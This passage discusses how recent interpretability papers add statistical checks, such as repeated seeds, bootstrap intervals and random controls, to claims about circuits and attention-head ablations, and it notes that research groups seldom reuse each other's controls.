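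Some recent papers already include the checks that BlackboxNLP's organisers asked for. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* repeats its experiments with 30 random seeds and uses separate prompts for finding, choosing and testing circuits. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) gives intervals from 2,000 bootstrap samples and compares its result with 1,000 control draws. Most of its findings held up when repeated on a smaller model, but one example, which had depended on GPT-2 being almost perfect at a copying task, did not. Both models scored zero on arithmetic, so removing a head couldn't lower their accuracy.

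These researchers share a concern but mostly use different procedures. They randomise different things, including weights, features and attention heads, and the threshold of 0.8 for circuits is only a suggestion. The clearest case of one group using another's check is Jacopin's study, which applied the random controls from the work on dead salmons to a result from Anthropic.
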